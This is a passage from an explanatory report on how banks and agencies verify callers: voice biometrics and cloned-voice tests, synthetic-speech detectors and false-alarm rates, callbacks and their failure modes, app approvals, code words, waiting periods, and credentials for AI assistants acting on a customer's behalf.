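Goldstein and Sattar write that some fraudsters now coach their victims in real time during calls. This is a problem for banks because a voice check would pass a coached customer, just as a perfect identity check would have passed Moratti's transfers. They suggest that changes in how intensely a customer speaks might reveal the coaching, but describe the idea as work in progress.

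Many systems also ask for a fixed passphrase, such as "my voice is my password." A customer says the same words whether she wants her balance or a new phone number on the account, so even a perfect match helps identify the speaker but doesn't show what she requested.

### How software compares voices

Voice comparison starts with enrolment. HMRC, the British tax authority, has callers repeat a passphrase up to five times, and software turns the sound and rhythm of the recordings into a numerical pattern called a voiceprint (*Voice Identification Privacy Notice*). Some systems need no passphrase. The US bank Chase builds the voiceprint while the customer talks to a representative about something else, using more than 100 characteristics such as pitch, accent and the shape of the vocal tract (*Security as unique as your voice*).

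On a later call the customer gives an account number, which the system uses to find the matching voiceprint. The software compares the new speech with that print and produces a score. In 2018 the Australian Taxation Office's system compared 140 characteristics, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*. HMRC also compares each caller with a generic voiceprint made from its customers' data. Many people sound roughly alike on the phone, so a fair resemblance to Hallam is weak evidence unless the caller resembles her much more than the average customer does.

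The institution then has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold admits more strangers (false acceptance), and a higher one turns away more real customers (false rejection). To take invented figures, a system might reject two customers in 100 and admit one stranger in 1,000 at a threshold of 70, but reject ten customers in 100 and admit one stranger in 20,000 at 85. Nearly all callers are genuine, so staff deal with rejected customers every day and may never notice an accepted stranger. That is a reason to set the threshold lower than security alone would suggest.

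Customers who fail a voice check are usually asked knowledge questions instead. HMRC warns that callers with severe laryngitis will fail and have to answer these questions. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5929733* concerns a customer of first direct, a British bank owned by HSBC, who failed the voice check on a call with poor reception. He distrusted the call handler's questions, didn't answer them, and ended the call before she could transfer him. He later moved to another bank. He blamed the failure on the software's handling of regional accents, but the ombudsman found no evidence for this.

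The ombudsman also accepted, in early 2026, that a voice can't be imitated the way a password or PIN can. Voice cloning has undermined that reasoning. An institution normally measures its false acceptance rate using strangers who speak in their own voices. Cloning software tries to reproduce the characteristics that the voiceprint records, so that rate is almost no guide to how often the system will accept a clone. Raising the threshold may not help much, since a good clone on a clear line could score higher than the real customer on a bad one.

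Voices also change with age. ACC, New Zealand's accident insurer, uses new recordings to update a customer's voiceprint, according to its *Voice verification and your privacy*. This should reduce false rejections, but a clone that got through once might become part of the voiceprint.

### Clones that passed

Journalists were the first to show publicly that a voice clone could pass a bank's check. In February 2023 a Vice reporter got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a recording he had made using a free AI tool (IAPP, *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording*, 2023). A Wall Street Journal reporter reportedly did the same at another bank. That spring Sherrod Brown, who chaired the US Senate's banking committee, asked six US banks and brokerages, including JP Morgan Chase and Charles Schwab, about the risk (Biometric Update, *6 US banks buttonholed on voice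 biometrics by chair of Senate banking*).

Also in 2023, a Guardian Australia journalist used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian benefits service. Four minutes of audio were enough to make the clone, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. He also needed his customer reference number, which a thief could find in discarded mail, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*.

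The BBC's test in late 2024 is the most fully described publicly. For *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl had an expert clone her voice from a radio interview. She phoned Santander, played the clone saying the passphrase, and got far enough that the bank asked why she was calling. The same recording worked at Halifax. She first used studio loudspeakers, then repeated the test at her kitchen table with an iPad. Both times she rang from her registered number, so a criminal would have needed her unlocked phone or a way to spoof its number.

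All these testers attacked their own accounts, and a reporter whose clone failed would have had less reason to publish. Biometric Update noted that the Guardian didn't say how many attempts its journalist made. The tests prove that clones could pass these systems, but they can't show how often. The most recent test is two years old, and both the systems and the cloning tools have changed since.

Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Santander and Halifax said that voice ID was safer than traditional knowledge questions, and they may well be right, given how many thieves answered the IRS's questions correctly. The strongest figures in its favour come from HSBC UK, which said in 2021 that its system had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, when 2.8 million active customers were using it. The bank produced that figure itself, before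 voice cloning was cheap.

Santander's statement that it has seen no fraud is weaker evidence. An impostor who gets through may only want to hear recent transactions, and the customer loses nothing at that point. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a fake bank employee because he knew about transactions on her account. A bank would probably record a later theft of this kind as a scam against the customer and never connect it with the earlier call.

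### Who still uses voice comparison

Government agencies in Australia and New Zealand still use voice recognition to verify callers. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated in November 2026, tells Centrelink customers that with a voiceprint they don't need a PIN or security questions, and that the system can detect impersonators and recordings. Centrelink doesn't let a nominee, someone officially appointed to deal with it for a customer, record a voiceprint on the customer's behalf, so a check of the customer's voice can't recognise even an approved human delegate. The Australian Taxation Office was still enrolling people in January, according to its *Privacy notice* (2026). New Zealand's tax office requires voice ID for some self-service options, according to Inland Revenue's *Verifying your identity*. In Britain, HMRC was introducing a new enrolment process for some customers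 in July 2025.

Banks and investment firms also still verify callers by voice. HSBC was offering voice ID in Britain in July 2026, and AIB's *What is Voice ID?* tells the Irish bank's customers that a spoken phrase replaces security questions. In the US, Chase offers voice ID to most customers, and so do the investment companies Schwab, Fidelity and Vanguard. Fidelity tells its customers that a voiceprint cannot be duplicated. This may be true of the stored file, but a thief who has cloned a customer's voice doesn't need the file.

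Some of these firms limit what a caller can do with a voice match alone. Schwab may still require a PIN for riskier transactions, and Chase may ask further questions depending on the request. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, bankers are also working on combining voice with a PIN or a security question and adding software to detect synthetic speech. Using the voice as one signal among several is easier to defend than the Centrelink system, where it replaces the PIN and the questions.

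The best-documented departures from voice ID are by suppliers. Amazon stopped taking new customers for its voice ID service in May 2025 and closed it a year later. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blamed weak investment and a lack of expertise, and Amazon referred its customers to Pindrop, which sells voice authentication. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* adds that call-centre voice recognition was always a niche business because of its cost and privacy laws. Then in August 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of new voice checks for its call-centre product that work whether a person or an AI agent answers the customer (Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026)). Voice clones may have hastened some of these exits, but commercial reasons are enough to explain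 them.

Some banks and agencies may have stopped using voice comparison without announcing it, while others are still adopting it. Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose a new voice authentication system in 2025. That July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint (PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*).

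### How well people recognise synthetic speech

Clerks without voice software have to judge by ear. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested how well people do this, using the openings of four scam calls about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Between them, two American men recorded each script in a calm and an urgent tone, and commercial software did the same with two stock voices. This produced 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, half of them synthetic. In the test, 22 adults in the US labeled each clip as human, AI or unsure, and could replay it once.

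The listeners labelled 132 of the 352 clips correctly, or 37.5 percent. The researchers call this worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a mistake. A listener who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and tossed a coin for the rest would also average 37.5 percent. A separate measure of how well listeners could tell the two kinds of clip apart came out close to zero, so they probably did about as well as guessing. Individual scores ran from two correct answers to 14. The nine listeners who had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes averaged 6.4 correct answers, against 6.0 for the whole group.

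Listeners took hesitations, "um" and emotional delivery as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions of every script. Very smooth or flat speech struck listeners as artificial, and for five of the eight human recordings "AI" was the most common answer. Listeners were often confident when they were wrong. A clerk who refused callers for sounding like machines would therefore turn away some real customers who speak in a monotone.

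The study is small, and its conditions differ from a clerk's. A clerk has several minutes and can ask questions, which should make a synthetic voice easier to detect, but doesn't expect one on half the calls, which should make it harder. The study also used generic voices, so it doesn't test whether people can spot a clone of someone they know. Vahl's colleagues at the BBC, who hear her voice regularly, had trouble telling her clone from her.

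Listeners did better in an earlier, larger experiment, done when synthetic speech was cruder. Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, played recordings in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted the synthetic ones 73 percent of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only a little.

### Detectors on telephone lines

Detection software is trained on large collections of real and synthetic speech to detect the traces that speech generators leave, many of them inaudible to people. A new generator may leave different traces, or fewer. A traditional phone line also removes some of the evidence, because it carries only the middle of the range of human hearing and loses the high-frequency detail.

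In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a dozen published detectors, trained them on a standard research collection, and tested them on real and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities from the internet. The detectors did far worse on this unfamiliar material, with error rates roughly ten times as high in the worst cases. The recordings weren't phone calls, and both detectors and generators have improved since.

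Goldstein and Sattar report that background noise, compression and distortion commonly reduce the accuracy of real-time systems that do well in the laboratory. They work for a fraud-detection company, which makes the admission more credible, but they don't give any rates. Vendors' figures are hard to use. After the Centrelink test, Nuance, which supplied the system, cited its own claim of 86 to 99 percent accuracy in detecting synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. If 86 percent is the share of clones it catches, about one in seven gets past. The claim also doesn't include how many real customers the software flags. Another vendor, Veridas, passed a laboratory test that required its software to block every fake the testers tried. That is a good result against those fakes, but the software may not block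 newer ones.

An institution can get a usable accuracy figure by testing the detector on its own calls. The test needs cloned voices from generators the vendor hasn't seen, played over ordinary phone lines, and a large sample of genuine customers' calls to count false alarms. Goldstein and Sattar find that banks that have tracked performance under their own call conditions are better prepared.

They also mention watermarks, inaudible markers that honest AI companies could add to synthetic speech, and suggest that a missing one could be a reason to investigate. But human speech has no watermark either, so a missing one would be suspicious only if other evidence already showed that the speech was synthetic. The watermark would also have to remain detectable over the phone line.

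### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate detector of synthetic voices produces mostly false alarms when impostors are rare. Suppose an institution takes 1,000,000 calls, 1,000 of them from impostors with synthetic voices and the rest from people speaking for themselves. If its detector catches 95 percent of the synthetic voices and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other calls, it will flag 950 impostors and 19,980 genuine callers.

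- It flags 950 of the 1,000 impostors and misses 50.
- It also flags 2 percent of the other 999,000 callers, or 19,980 people.
- Of its 20,930 alarms, 950 are right, or about 4.5 percent.

A clerk who hung up at every alarm would cut off 21 honest callers for each impostor. The detector would have to flag fewer than one honest caller in 1,000 for half its alarms to be right. Human impostors, like the research assistants who got phone numbers moved in 2019, would trigger it only by accident.

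An alarm that is right only one time in 22 can still be a good reason to check further. A flagged caller is about 45 times as likely to be a synthetic impostor as a caller picked at random. If each alarm led to an extra five-minute check, staff would spend about 1,740 hours on these checks, compared with more than 83,000 hours if they checked every call this way.

This calculation assumes that honest callers use their own voices. Suppose instead that 100,000 of the million calls come from customers' AI assistants doing what the customers asked. The table compares the original detector with one that always correctly identifies whether speech is synthetic.

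| | No honest assistants | 100,000 honest assistants | 100,000 honest assistants, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors flagged | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Honest people flagged | 19,980 | 17,980 | 0 |
| Honest assistants flagged | 0 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Even a detector that identified synthetic speech perfectly would raise 99 percent of its alarms on honest calls, because customers' assistants and thieves' agents both use synthetic voices. People who use a synthetic voice because they can't speak would also set it off.

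AI agents also make it harder to use voiceprints to catch thieves. The Australian Taxation Office sometimes creates voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records, and these could help staff recognise a thief who calls about many accounts in the same voice. But a thief's agent can change its voice between calls. If it uses one of an assistant's standard voices, its voiceprint will also match every honest customer whose assistant uses that voice.

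Some vendors have begun to treat whether a caller is a machine as a separate question. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that Pindrop and others are adding "agent detection" to their fraud products. Reality Defender, which sells detection tools, warns that AI callers can take up support staff's time and distort fraud statistics (reported in McConvey, 2026, *The agentic caller always rings at scale*). If a bank counted every synthetic voice as attempted fraud, its recorded fraud rate would rise sharply as customers bought assistants, even if thieves made no more calls than before. The bank would do better to record synthetic speech and failed identity checks separately.

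## Calling back and other independent confirmation

Personal details, displayed numbers and voices all come from the caller's side of the line. In a callback, the clerk rings a number from the institution's own records, so the caller doesn't choose who picks up. Ringing a number the caller has just given, or waiting for the caller to ring again, doesn't count as a callback, though people use the word loosely.

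### The steps of a callback

Suppose a caller who gives Ruth Hallam's name asks her bank to send $4,000 to a new payee.

1. The clerk writes down the request before checking it: the amount, the payee's name and account number, the time and the displayed number.
2. The clerk says that the bank will ring back, and ends the call.
3. The clerk takes a phone number from the bank's records and checks that the bank held it before the request came in.
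4. The clerk rings that number and asks for Ruth Hallam by name.
5. The clerk asks what she wants the bank to do, and she states the amount and the payee herself.
6. The clerk logs the number, where it came from, who answered and what she said.
7. The bank sends the payment, on the terms she stated.

Most official advice on callbacks is for companies that pay suppliers, but its core applies to other institutions too. Avon and Somerset Police, an English force, tell businesses to verify payments and supplier details in person or by calling a known number. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Protecting Against Business Email Compromise and Payment Fraud* (2025), asks for a phone call after every change of bank details, however minor it looks. It also mentions an Irish local authority that paid more than €500,000 on a false invoice without a second check and never got the money back.

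The second step matters because fraudsters know about callbacks. The US bank J.P. Morgan warns that they sometimes ring first so that the payments clerk feels the confirming call has already happened. Hang Seng Bank's *Checklist* gives the same warning and treats an excuse for why nobody can ring back as suspicious in itself.

Advice on where to find the callback number is less consistent. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) suggests looking up a supposed official's number on the internet, while J.P. Morgan warns that criminals create fake websites and search results. A number already on file is better, provided that nobody changed it recently. If there is none, a clerk can use a printed directory, an old invoice or a web address typed in by hand, and should leave search results until last.

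A callback can fail even when it reaches the right company. In one of J.P. Morgan's scenarios, an employee calls a supplier's real accounting department to check new bank details. The department emails its finance chief, but a fraudster controls that mailbox and approves the change. The supplier's staff then unknowingly pass the false approval on to the employee. The employee should have spoken to the person responsible for the change.

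The British bank RBS lists failing to confirm the account details as a common mistake. Having the customer state the details is stricter than reading them out and waiting for a yes. NIST no longer accepts login prompts that ask users to compare two codes and approve, because people approve without comparing. A customer who hears a clerk read out eight digits may well say yes without checking them. Having the customer state the details also exposes cases where a delegate asked for something slightly different from what the customer wanted.

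After paying, the institution can ask the real payee whether the money arrived, as NatWest advises. This can't prevent the first wrong payment but may prevent another.

### Why independence does the work

An impostor who faces two checks has to pass both. The chance of that is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that the first is passed).

Suppose half of impostors can answer the bank's personal questions, as about half did on the IRS website, and one in 50 of those could also answer a call to the customer's registered phone. Then one impostor in 100 gets through (0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01). If the clerk instead calls a number that the caller supplied, an accomplice can answer, so nearly all the impostors who passed the questions also pass this check, and about half of all impostors get through.

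A company surveyed by the US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) reported that someone posing as a client emailed it new bank details, and its payments team called the number in the email to confirm them. The company was saved by luck, because its system failed to store the new details and the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the bank returned the transfer because the fraudulent account couldn't accept it.

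Calling back on a number from the records doesn't guarantee that the two checks are independent. Suppose 1,000 impostors try a bank, and 50 have taken over the customer's phone number. Another ten spoof the number and get an A-level signature they shouldn't have. Half of the 1,000 can answer personal questions. These figures are invented to illustrate which pairs of checks are worth having.

| Checks the bank makes | Impostors who pass, out of 1,000 |
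|---|---|
| Personal questions | 500 |
| Displayed number with an A-level signature | 60 |
| Callback | 50 |
| Displayed number, then callback | 50 |
| Personal questions, then callback | 25 |

Used alone, the displayed number is a much better check than personal questions, but it adds nothing to a callback, because any thief who can answer the customer's phone can also make her number appear. Personal questions are a weak check, but they test something different, so adding them to a callback would halve the number of thieves who get through. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a thief who has stolen her number is likely to have bought her personal details too.

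At Fideuram, the chairman received the false chief executive's message, a call in a familiar lawyer's voice and, according to Il Post, emails with the account details. The head of finance received a separate message. If each of these four had a one in ten chance of deceiving its target, and they were independent, the chance of all four succeeding would have been one in 10,000. But the same gang was behind all of them, and anyone who believed the first message had good reason to believe the rest, so the chance of all four succeeding would have been close to one in ten.

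Calling the real chief executive on the number the chairman already had would have been a better check, because the gang would have needed that man's own phone to answer. Calling the law firm's switchboard would also have been better. Less than a month earlier, Switzerland's NCSC had described lawyers as a recurring feature of this kind of fraud in *Week 4* (2026). Fideuram's chairman knew the lawyer's voice, but the NCSC explained that most victims don't, so the impostor needn't imitate it well.

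### How callbacks fail

The most damaging failure starts with a change of phone number. If the clerk in the opening example registers an impostor's mobile as Ruth Hallam's, the next callback will go to the impostor, and the log will record that staff followed the procedure. NatWest tells businesses to treat a supplier's request to change its phone number as suspicious, as they would a change of bank details. An institution can also wait until a new number has been on file for some weeks before using it for callbacks, and ring the old one in the meantime. US phone companies similarly wait before they post call records to a new address.

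A thief who has stolen the customer's number will also answer the callback. Checking for a recent SIM change may expose that, but it won't reveal call forwarding. The FBI (2024) warns that criminals get a victim's phone company to forward calls, or to ring a second phone at the same time. Some persuade the customer to switch on forwarding. The American credit union UCCU points out that verification calls then go to the scammer. Because the number is right and the SIM card is still in the customer's phone, a clerk has no obvious way to tell that the call was forwarded. A callback shows only that someone can answer the line, so for a request that could do damage, the clerk still needs evidence of who answered, or a second way to confirm the request that doesn't use the phone network.

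Callbacks often go unanswered. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which roughly 85 percent of consumers no longer pick up calls from unknown numbers. An unanswered callback should leave the request on hold, but a clerk with a queue and an insistent customer may be tempted to treat the attempt as enough. RBS accepts that companies sometimes can't ring an overseas supplier, and suggests checking that the request came by encrypted email. This is weak protection, because encryption stops outsiders from reading a message but doesn't stop a fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox from sending one.

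Staff also skip the callback. J.P. Morgan describes a company that dismissed its bank's warning about a payment because it assumed that staff had followed the rules. In fact, a junior employee had skipped the callback. RBS adds that fraudsters may say a colleague has already made it. Suppose a callback would stop 98 impostors in 100, but staff skip it one time in ten. Of 1,000 impostors, 100 would get through because nobody calls back, and another 18 would get past the callback itself. Halving the number of skipped callbacks would stop 49 more impostors, while halving the callback's own error rate would stop nine more.

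Staff probably skip the callback more often for impostors than for the average caller, since impostors press hardest for an exception. Switzerland's NCSC wants companies to rule out exceptions even for instructions from senior management, and to regard staff who question such instructions as doing their jobs well. A stronger measure is software that won't save new bank details until someone has filled in the callback log. Staff then can't forget the callback, and an impostor has to persuade them to falsify the log.

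In the newest kind of failure, an assistant confirms its own request, with no thief involved. Suppose Ruth Hallam's assistant asks the bank to send the $4,000, and the clerk calls her mobile to check. Software may answer that call too. Pixel phones, for example, can already greet unknown callers with an automated voice that asks what they want. If the same assistant makes the request and answers the call, it can repeat the amount and payee exactly, even if it misunderstood Hallam. The clerk will have reached the right phone through an independent channel without hearing from Hallam herself.

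Asking to speak to Hallam herself helps if her AI assistant admits to being an assistant. A clerk who suspects the assistant is posing as Hallam can switch to a confirmation method that requires Hallam's fingerprint or face. Hallam might want her assistant to confirm payments for her, but she would need to have told the bank beforehand.

### Apps, second approvers, code words and delays

Other methods can replace or supplement a callback. They differ in what an impostor must do to defeat them and in what happens if the customer doesn't respond.

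| Method | What an impostor would need | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | Someone to answer the registered phone | The request stays on hold |
| Approval in an app | The enrolled device, or a customer who approves by mistake | The request stays on hold |
| Second approver | A story that convinces two colleagues | The request stays on hold |
| Agreed code word | The word | The request stays on hold |
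| Waiting period with a notice | A customer who misses the notice | The request goes through |

#### Approval in an app

The bank sends a message to the app on a device that Hallam enrolled earlier, and she approves or refuses the request. Unlike a bare code, the message describes the requested action. It travels over an encrypted internet connection, so a stolen number or a forwarded line doesn't help a thief.

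An app that only asks the user to tap "approve" is vulnerable because attackers who already have a password sometimes send one login prompt after another until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST therefore requires the user to carry a secret from one channel to the other. On a phone call, the clerk could read out a six-digit number for Hallam to type into her app. An impostor would hear the number but couldn't enter it without the app, and Hallam would see a request she didn't make and have no number to type. NIST doesn't let the app offer a short list of numbers to pick from, because people can guess. The number must expire within ten minutes, and NIST recommends limiting how many prompts a bank can send.

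An impostor can still phone Hallam at the same moment, pose as the bank and give her the number to type. The wording on the screen is then the last thing that could alert her, so "Send $4,000 to a new payee?" is much better than "Confirm your identity?" Customers who don't have a smartphone, or have just lost theirs, need another method.

#### A second approver

U.S. Bank advises companies not to let one person request, approve and carry out a transfer. RBS offers software that requires two approvals above an amount the customer chooses. Requiring a second person protects against a dishonest employee, which a callback may not. In AFP's survey, 3 percent of the organisations that encountered payment fraud in 2025 named an insider as a source of it.

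Approval by a second person protects much less against an outside deception if both people look at the same papers. One company told AFP that a scammer had taken over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which staff processed with all the usual approval steps. An invoice that has convinced one employee is quite likely to convince another. The second person is more useful if they make the callback themselves.

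#### Code words

The FBI's 2025 warning *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* recommends that families agree on a secret word to verify one another. Companies can do the same for large transfers, and AFP specifies that the passcode must not be in an email. Asking for a code word still tests what the caller knows, but it is better than asking for a birth date because only the two parties know the word and neither uses it anywhere else.

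A code word becomes less secure each time it is used, since anyone who hears it can repeat it. An impostor who gets an executive to say the word can then use it, and an assistant that keeps transcripts of its owner's calls also stores the word. The question that reportedly ended the call at Ferrari, about a recently recommended book, avoids this problem because the executive could make it up on the spot. This approach only works between people who know each other, so code words and such questions suit a charity and its few regular grantees better than a bank with millions of customers.

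#### Waiting periods

Ireland's NCSC advises companies to delay large payments by default and notes that they recover little of their money unless someone reports the fraud within hours. Fideuram's experience was consistent with this. It recovered the payments it made on the day the fraud came to light but lost most of the money it had sent earlier.

A delay alone might not have saved the rest. A Portuguese bank raised the alarm after receiving the money, and it would have had nothing to notice if Fideuram had held the payments for two days. A waiting period helps if someone uses the time, for example by sending a notice to the customer's old phone number and address and asking her to object. But silence counts as consent, so a customer who is in hospital or doesn't open the letter loses her protection. A delay is therefore useful in addition to a callback but doesn't adequately replace one.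 It is also hard on a customer who has really lost her phone and needs access today.

### Evidence that confirmation works

The police forces, agencies and banks that recommend callbacks don't publish figures for how many frauds callbacks prevent. The closest evidence is a January 2026 AFP survey, which asked 465 corporate treasury staff what checks they used and how well they thought each worked. Ninety-four percent of organisations verified transfers by ringing an authorized contact on a number from official records, and 63 percent rated this very effective. Sign-off by senior managers was equally common, but only 52 percent rated it very effective. Fifty-two percent also rated passcodes very effective, though only 42 percent of organisations used them.

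These are opinions, and a treasurer who has never had a loss may credit whichever control is in place. The near-universal use of callbacks is also weak evidence of how carefully staff make them. Seventy-six percent of the organisations still experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025, but that figure includes forged cheques, which a callback to the payee wouldn't catch.

Google reported in 2019 that, for website logins, texting a code to a user's recovery phone stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of attacks aimed at a particular person. A prompt on the user's own device stopped 99 percent and 90 percent. Device prompts would probably also work better than texted codes for phone calls, since they avoid the weaknesses of the phone network. The percentages would probably differ, because a caller can talk an employee into skipping a step. A bank could measure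 how well its own callbacks work the way the Princeton researchers tested phone companies, by having test callers try to get past them.

### Proving the institution to the customer

When Hallam's bank calls her back about a payment, she hears from a stranger who says he works there, which is how many frauds against customers begin. Banks that rely on callbacks therefore need to give customers a way to verify the calls. The FFIEC recommends that banks explain to customers how to tell whether a communication is legitimate.

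Customers who improvise a check tend to make the same mistake as clerks and treat personal details as proof of identity. Krebs on Security (2020), a security news site, describes a man called Mitch who got a call from a woman posing as a bank employee. When she asked for his address, he told her to read it to him instead. She gave the address of the house he grew up in, apparently from public records. When he balked, she said that there were cameras over her head and she was only doing her job, and he put the error down to inexperience. Even the correct address would not have shown that she worked for the bank.

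The simplest reliable check is for the customer to hang up and ring the number on her payment card. A clerk can make this easier by giving her a reference that connects her to the right desk. Clerks can also give the caller a random word during the first call and repeat it when they call the customer back. She will recognise the word only if she made the request, and knowing it doesn't help an impostor.

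Android phones can now do some of this automatically. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes "verified financial calls", which work when the customer has signed in to her bank's app on the phone. When a call appears to come from the bank, the phone checks through the app whether the bank is really calling, and ends the call if the bank can't confirm it. Banks can also mark numbers they never call from as inbound-only, and the phone then ends any call that displays one.

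This is strong protection against spoofing because the answer comes through the app, not the call. It only covers participating banks and calls that display a number the bank has registered, so a fraudster who calls from an unknown mobile and says he works for the bank never triggers the check. A participating bank must also connect its callback staff to the system, or customers' phones will presumably hang up on them.

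In June 2026 Google extended the idea to calls between individuals. Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit (2026), in *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*, explain how "fake call detection" works when both people use Google's phone app:

1. When a contact calls, the contact's phone sends the receiving phone a silent, encrypted signal that the call is real.
2. If the signal doesn't arrive, the receiving phone asks the contact's actual device whether it is making a call.
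3. If the device reports that it isn't, a warning on the screen advises the user to hang up.

The second step is a callback made by software within seconds, which doesn't rely on anyone doubting a familiar voice. It could help a charity's treasurer who gets an urgent call that displays the chair's number. But both phones need the right app and settings, and if the chair's phone is switched off, there is presumably no reply and so no warning. The feature also confirms only which device is calling, so someone else using the chair's unlocked phone would pass. It wouldn't have helped at Fideuram, where the chairman could see that the first message didn't come from the chief executive's number.

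## Credentials for an agent that calls for someone

A callback or an app prompt brings Ruth Hallam back into a task she had handed to her assistant. To avoid this, the institution needs a record, before the call, of what she has allowed the assistant to do. Institutions have long kept such records for human delegates, and those records contain most of what an AI agent's credential would need.

### How institutions handle human delegates

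In England and Wales, people can sign a lasting power of attorney (LPA) appointing one or more "attorneys", often relatives, to make decisions about their money or health. To deal with a bank, an attorney can create an access code online, made up of the letter V and 12 other characters. The government's *Add an LPA to your Use an LPA account* tells attorneys to create a separate code for each organisation, and each code lasts 50 days. According to Cynergy Bank's *Power of attorney*, attorneys can give that bank their code by phone.

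Bank staff enter the code on a government website with the surname of the donor, the person who signed the LPA. The code itself contains no information about the donor. The website shows whether the LPA is still valid, who the attorneys are and what limits the donor has set, as *View a lasting power of attorney* explains. It also logs which organisation looked and when, and the donor can read the log. A paper LPA is less reliable because the donor may have removed an attorney since registering it, as *Using the View an LPA service* warns. The website gives each attorney's name, address and birth date, but a valid code doesn't show that the caller is one of them, so the bank must still establish that.

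A lasting power of attorney (LPA) gives far more power than an assistant needs for one errand, but banks offer a narrower arrangement called a third-party mandate. Under Nationwide's version, described in *What is a Third Party Mandate and how does it work?*, a trusted person can withdraw up to £500 a day and pay bills of up to £5,000, for at most 12 months. A one-off version ends after a single withdrawal. The trusted person can't change the customer's address or phone number, and must bring proof of identity to a branch every time, because the mandate doesn't cover phone or online banking.

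HSBC UK's *Third party mandate* is broader, covering phone banking and large payments abroad. Santander's *Third party access* gives the delegate a separate card and PIN, so the bank can presumably tell whether the delegate or the account holder used the account. Cancelling a delegate's access takes up to two working days at Nationwide and up to ten at HSBC UK. Ten working days may be tolerable for a neighbour who collects cash, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its instructions could make hundreds of calls in that time.

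The US tax agency (IRS) has separate rules for speaking for a taxpayer and seeing their records. Only an individual with the right to practise before the agency can hold a power of attorney, so an AI agent can't. But a taxpayer can appoint anyone, including a business, to see the records for a particular tax and period, and can agree orally to let the IRS talk to someone they have brought along. Staff record these permissions in a central file, and most requests made through the online account for tax professionals are recorded there immediately, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021). The fraudsters who used the IRS's line for tax professionals still got past its checks. A register of permissions helps only if staff also check that the caller is the delegate it names.

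These arrangements suggest what a credential for an AI assistant must contain.

| What the institution must know | Example for human delegates | Equivalent for Hallam's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The donor's name on an LPA | Her account |
| Delegate | The attorney's name, address and birth date | The product, the company that runs it and her own copy of it |
| Scope | Nationwide's limits on cash and bills | One kind of request about one bill |
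| Expiry | 12 months, or a single withdrawal | One call or one day |
| How to revoke it | A call, letter or visit to the bank | A button in an app that works at once |
| How to check it | The government website's current record | A lookup the clerk can make during the call |

Expiry matters more for a software delegate than for a human one. According to *Manage a bank account for someone else (web version)*, HSBC UK cancels a mandate when it learns that either party is losing mental capacity, and an ordinary power of attorney also lapses if the donor loses capacity. A human delegate would usually notice that the customer had lost capacity or died, but an assistant may keep making the same monthly call afterwards.

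### Acting as the customer or for the customer

When an assistant logs in or phones as Hallam, the records show only her. In the same way, a budgeting app that logs in with a customer's password leaves records that show only the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards used across the web. The paper calls this practice impersonation, even though the user has agreed to it. It recommends delegation instead, in which the software acts openly under its own credential, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the software took an action.

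Banks already have this problem on their websites. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major US banks have found outside agents inside customers' accounts. The agents generally had the customer's permission and password, but this breaks most banks' rules. Some banks have also tracked agents contacting their call centres. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorized an agent or the agent had "gone rogue". American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes Chris Ward, a payments executive at the US bank Truist, who built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

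The usual technical form of delegation is an access token, a small digitally signed record that a program presents with each request. OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "allow this app to see your calendar", creates one in these steps:

1. The assistant sends Hallam to the bank's own website or app.
2. She signs in there, so the assistant never receives her password.
3. The bank lists what the assistant wants to do, and she agrees or refuses.
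4. The bank issues a token to the assistant, with a list of permitted actions and an expiry time.
5. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the bank checks it before acting.

A token can have one field for the "subject", here Hallam, and another for the "actor", here her assistant. If the token names only the subject, the bank's log will show that Hallam looked at her October statement. If it names both, the log will show that her assistant looked at it for her, and the bank can withdraw the assistant's access without affecting hers.

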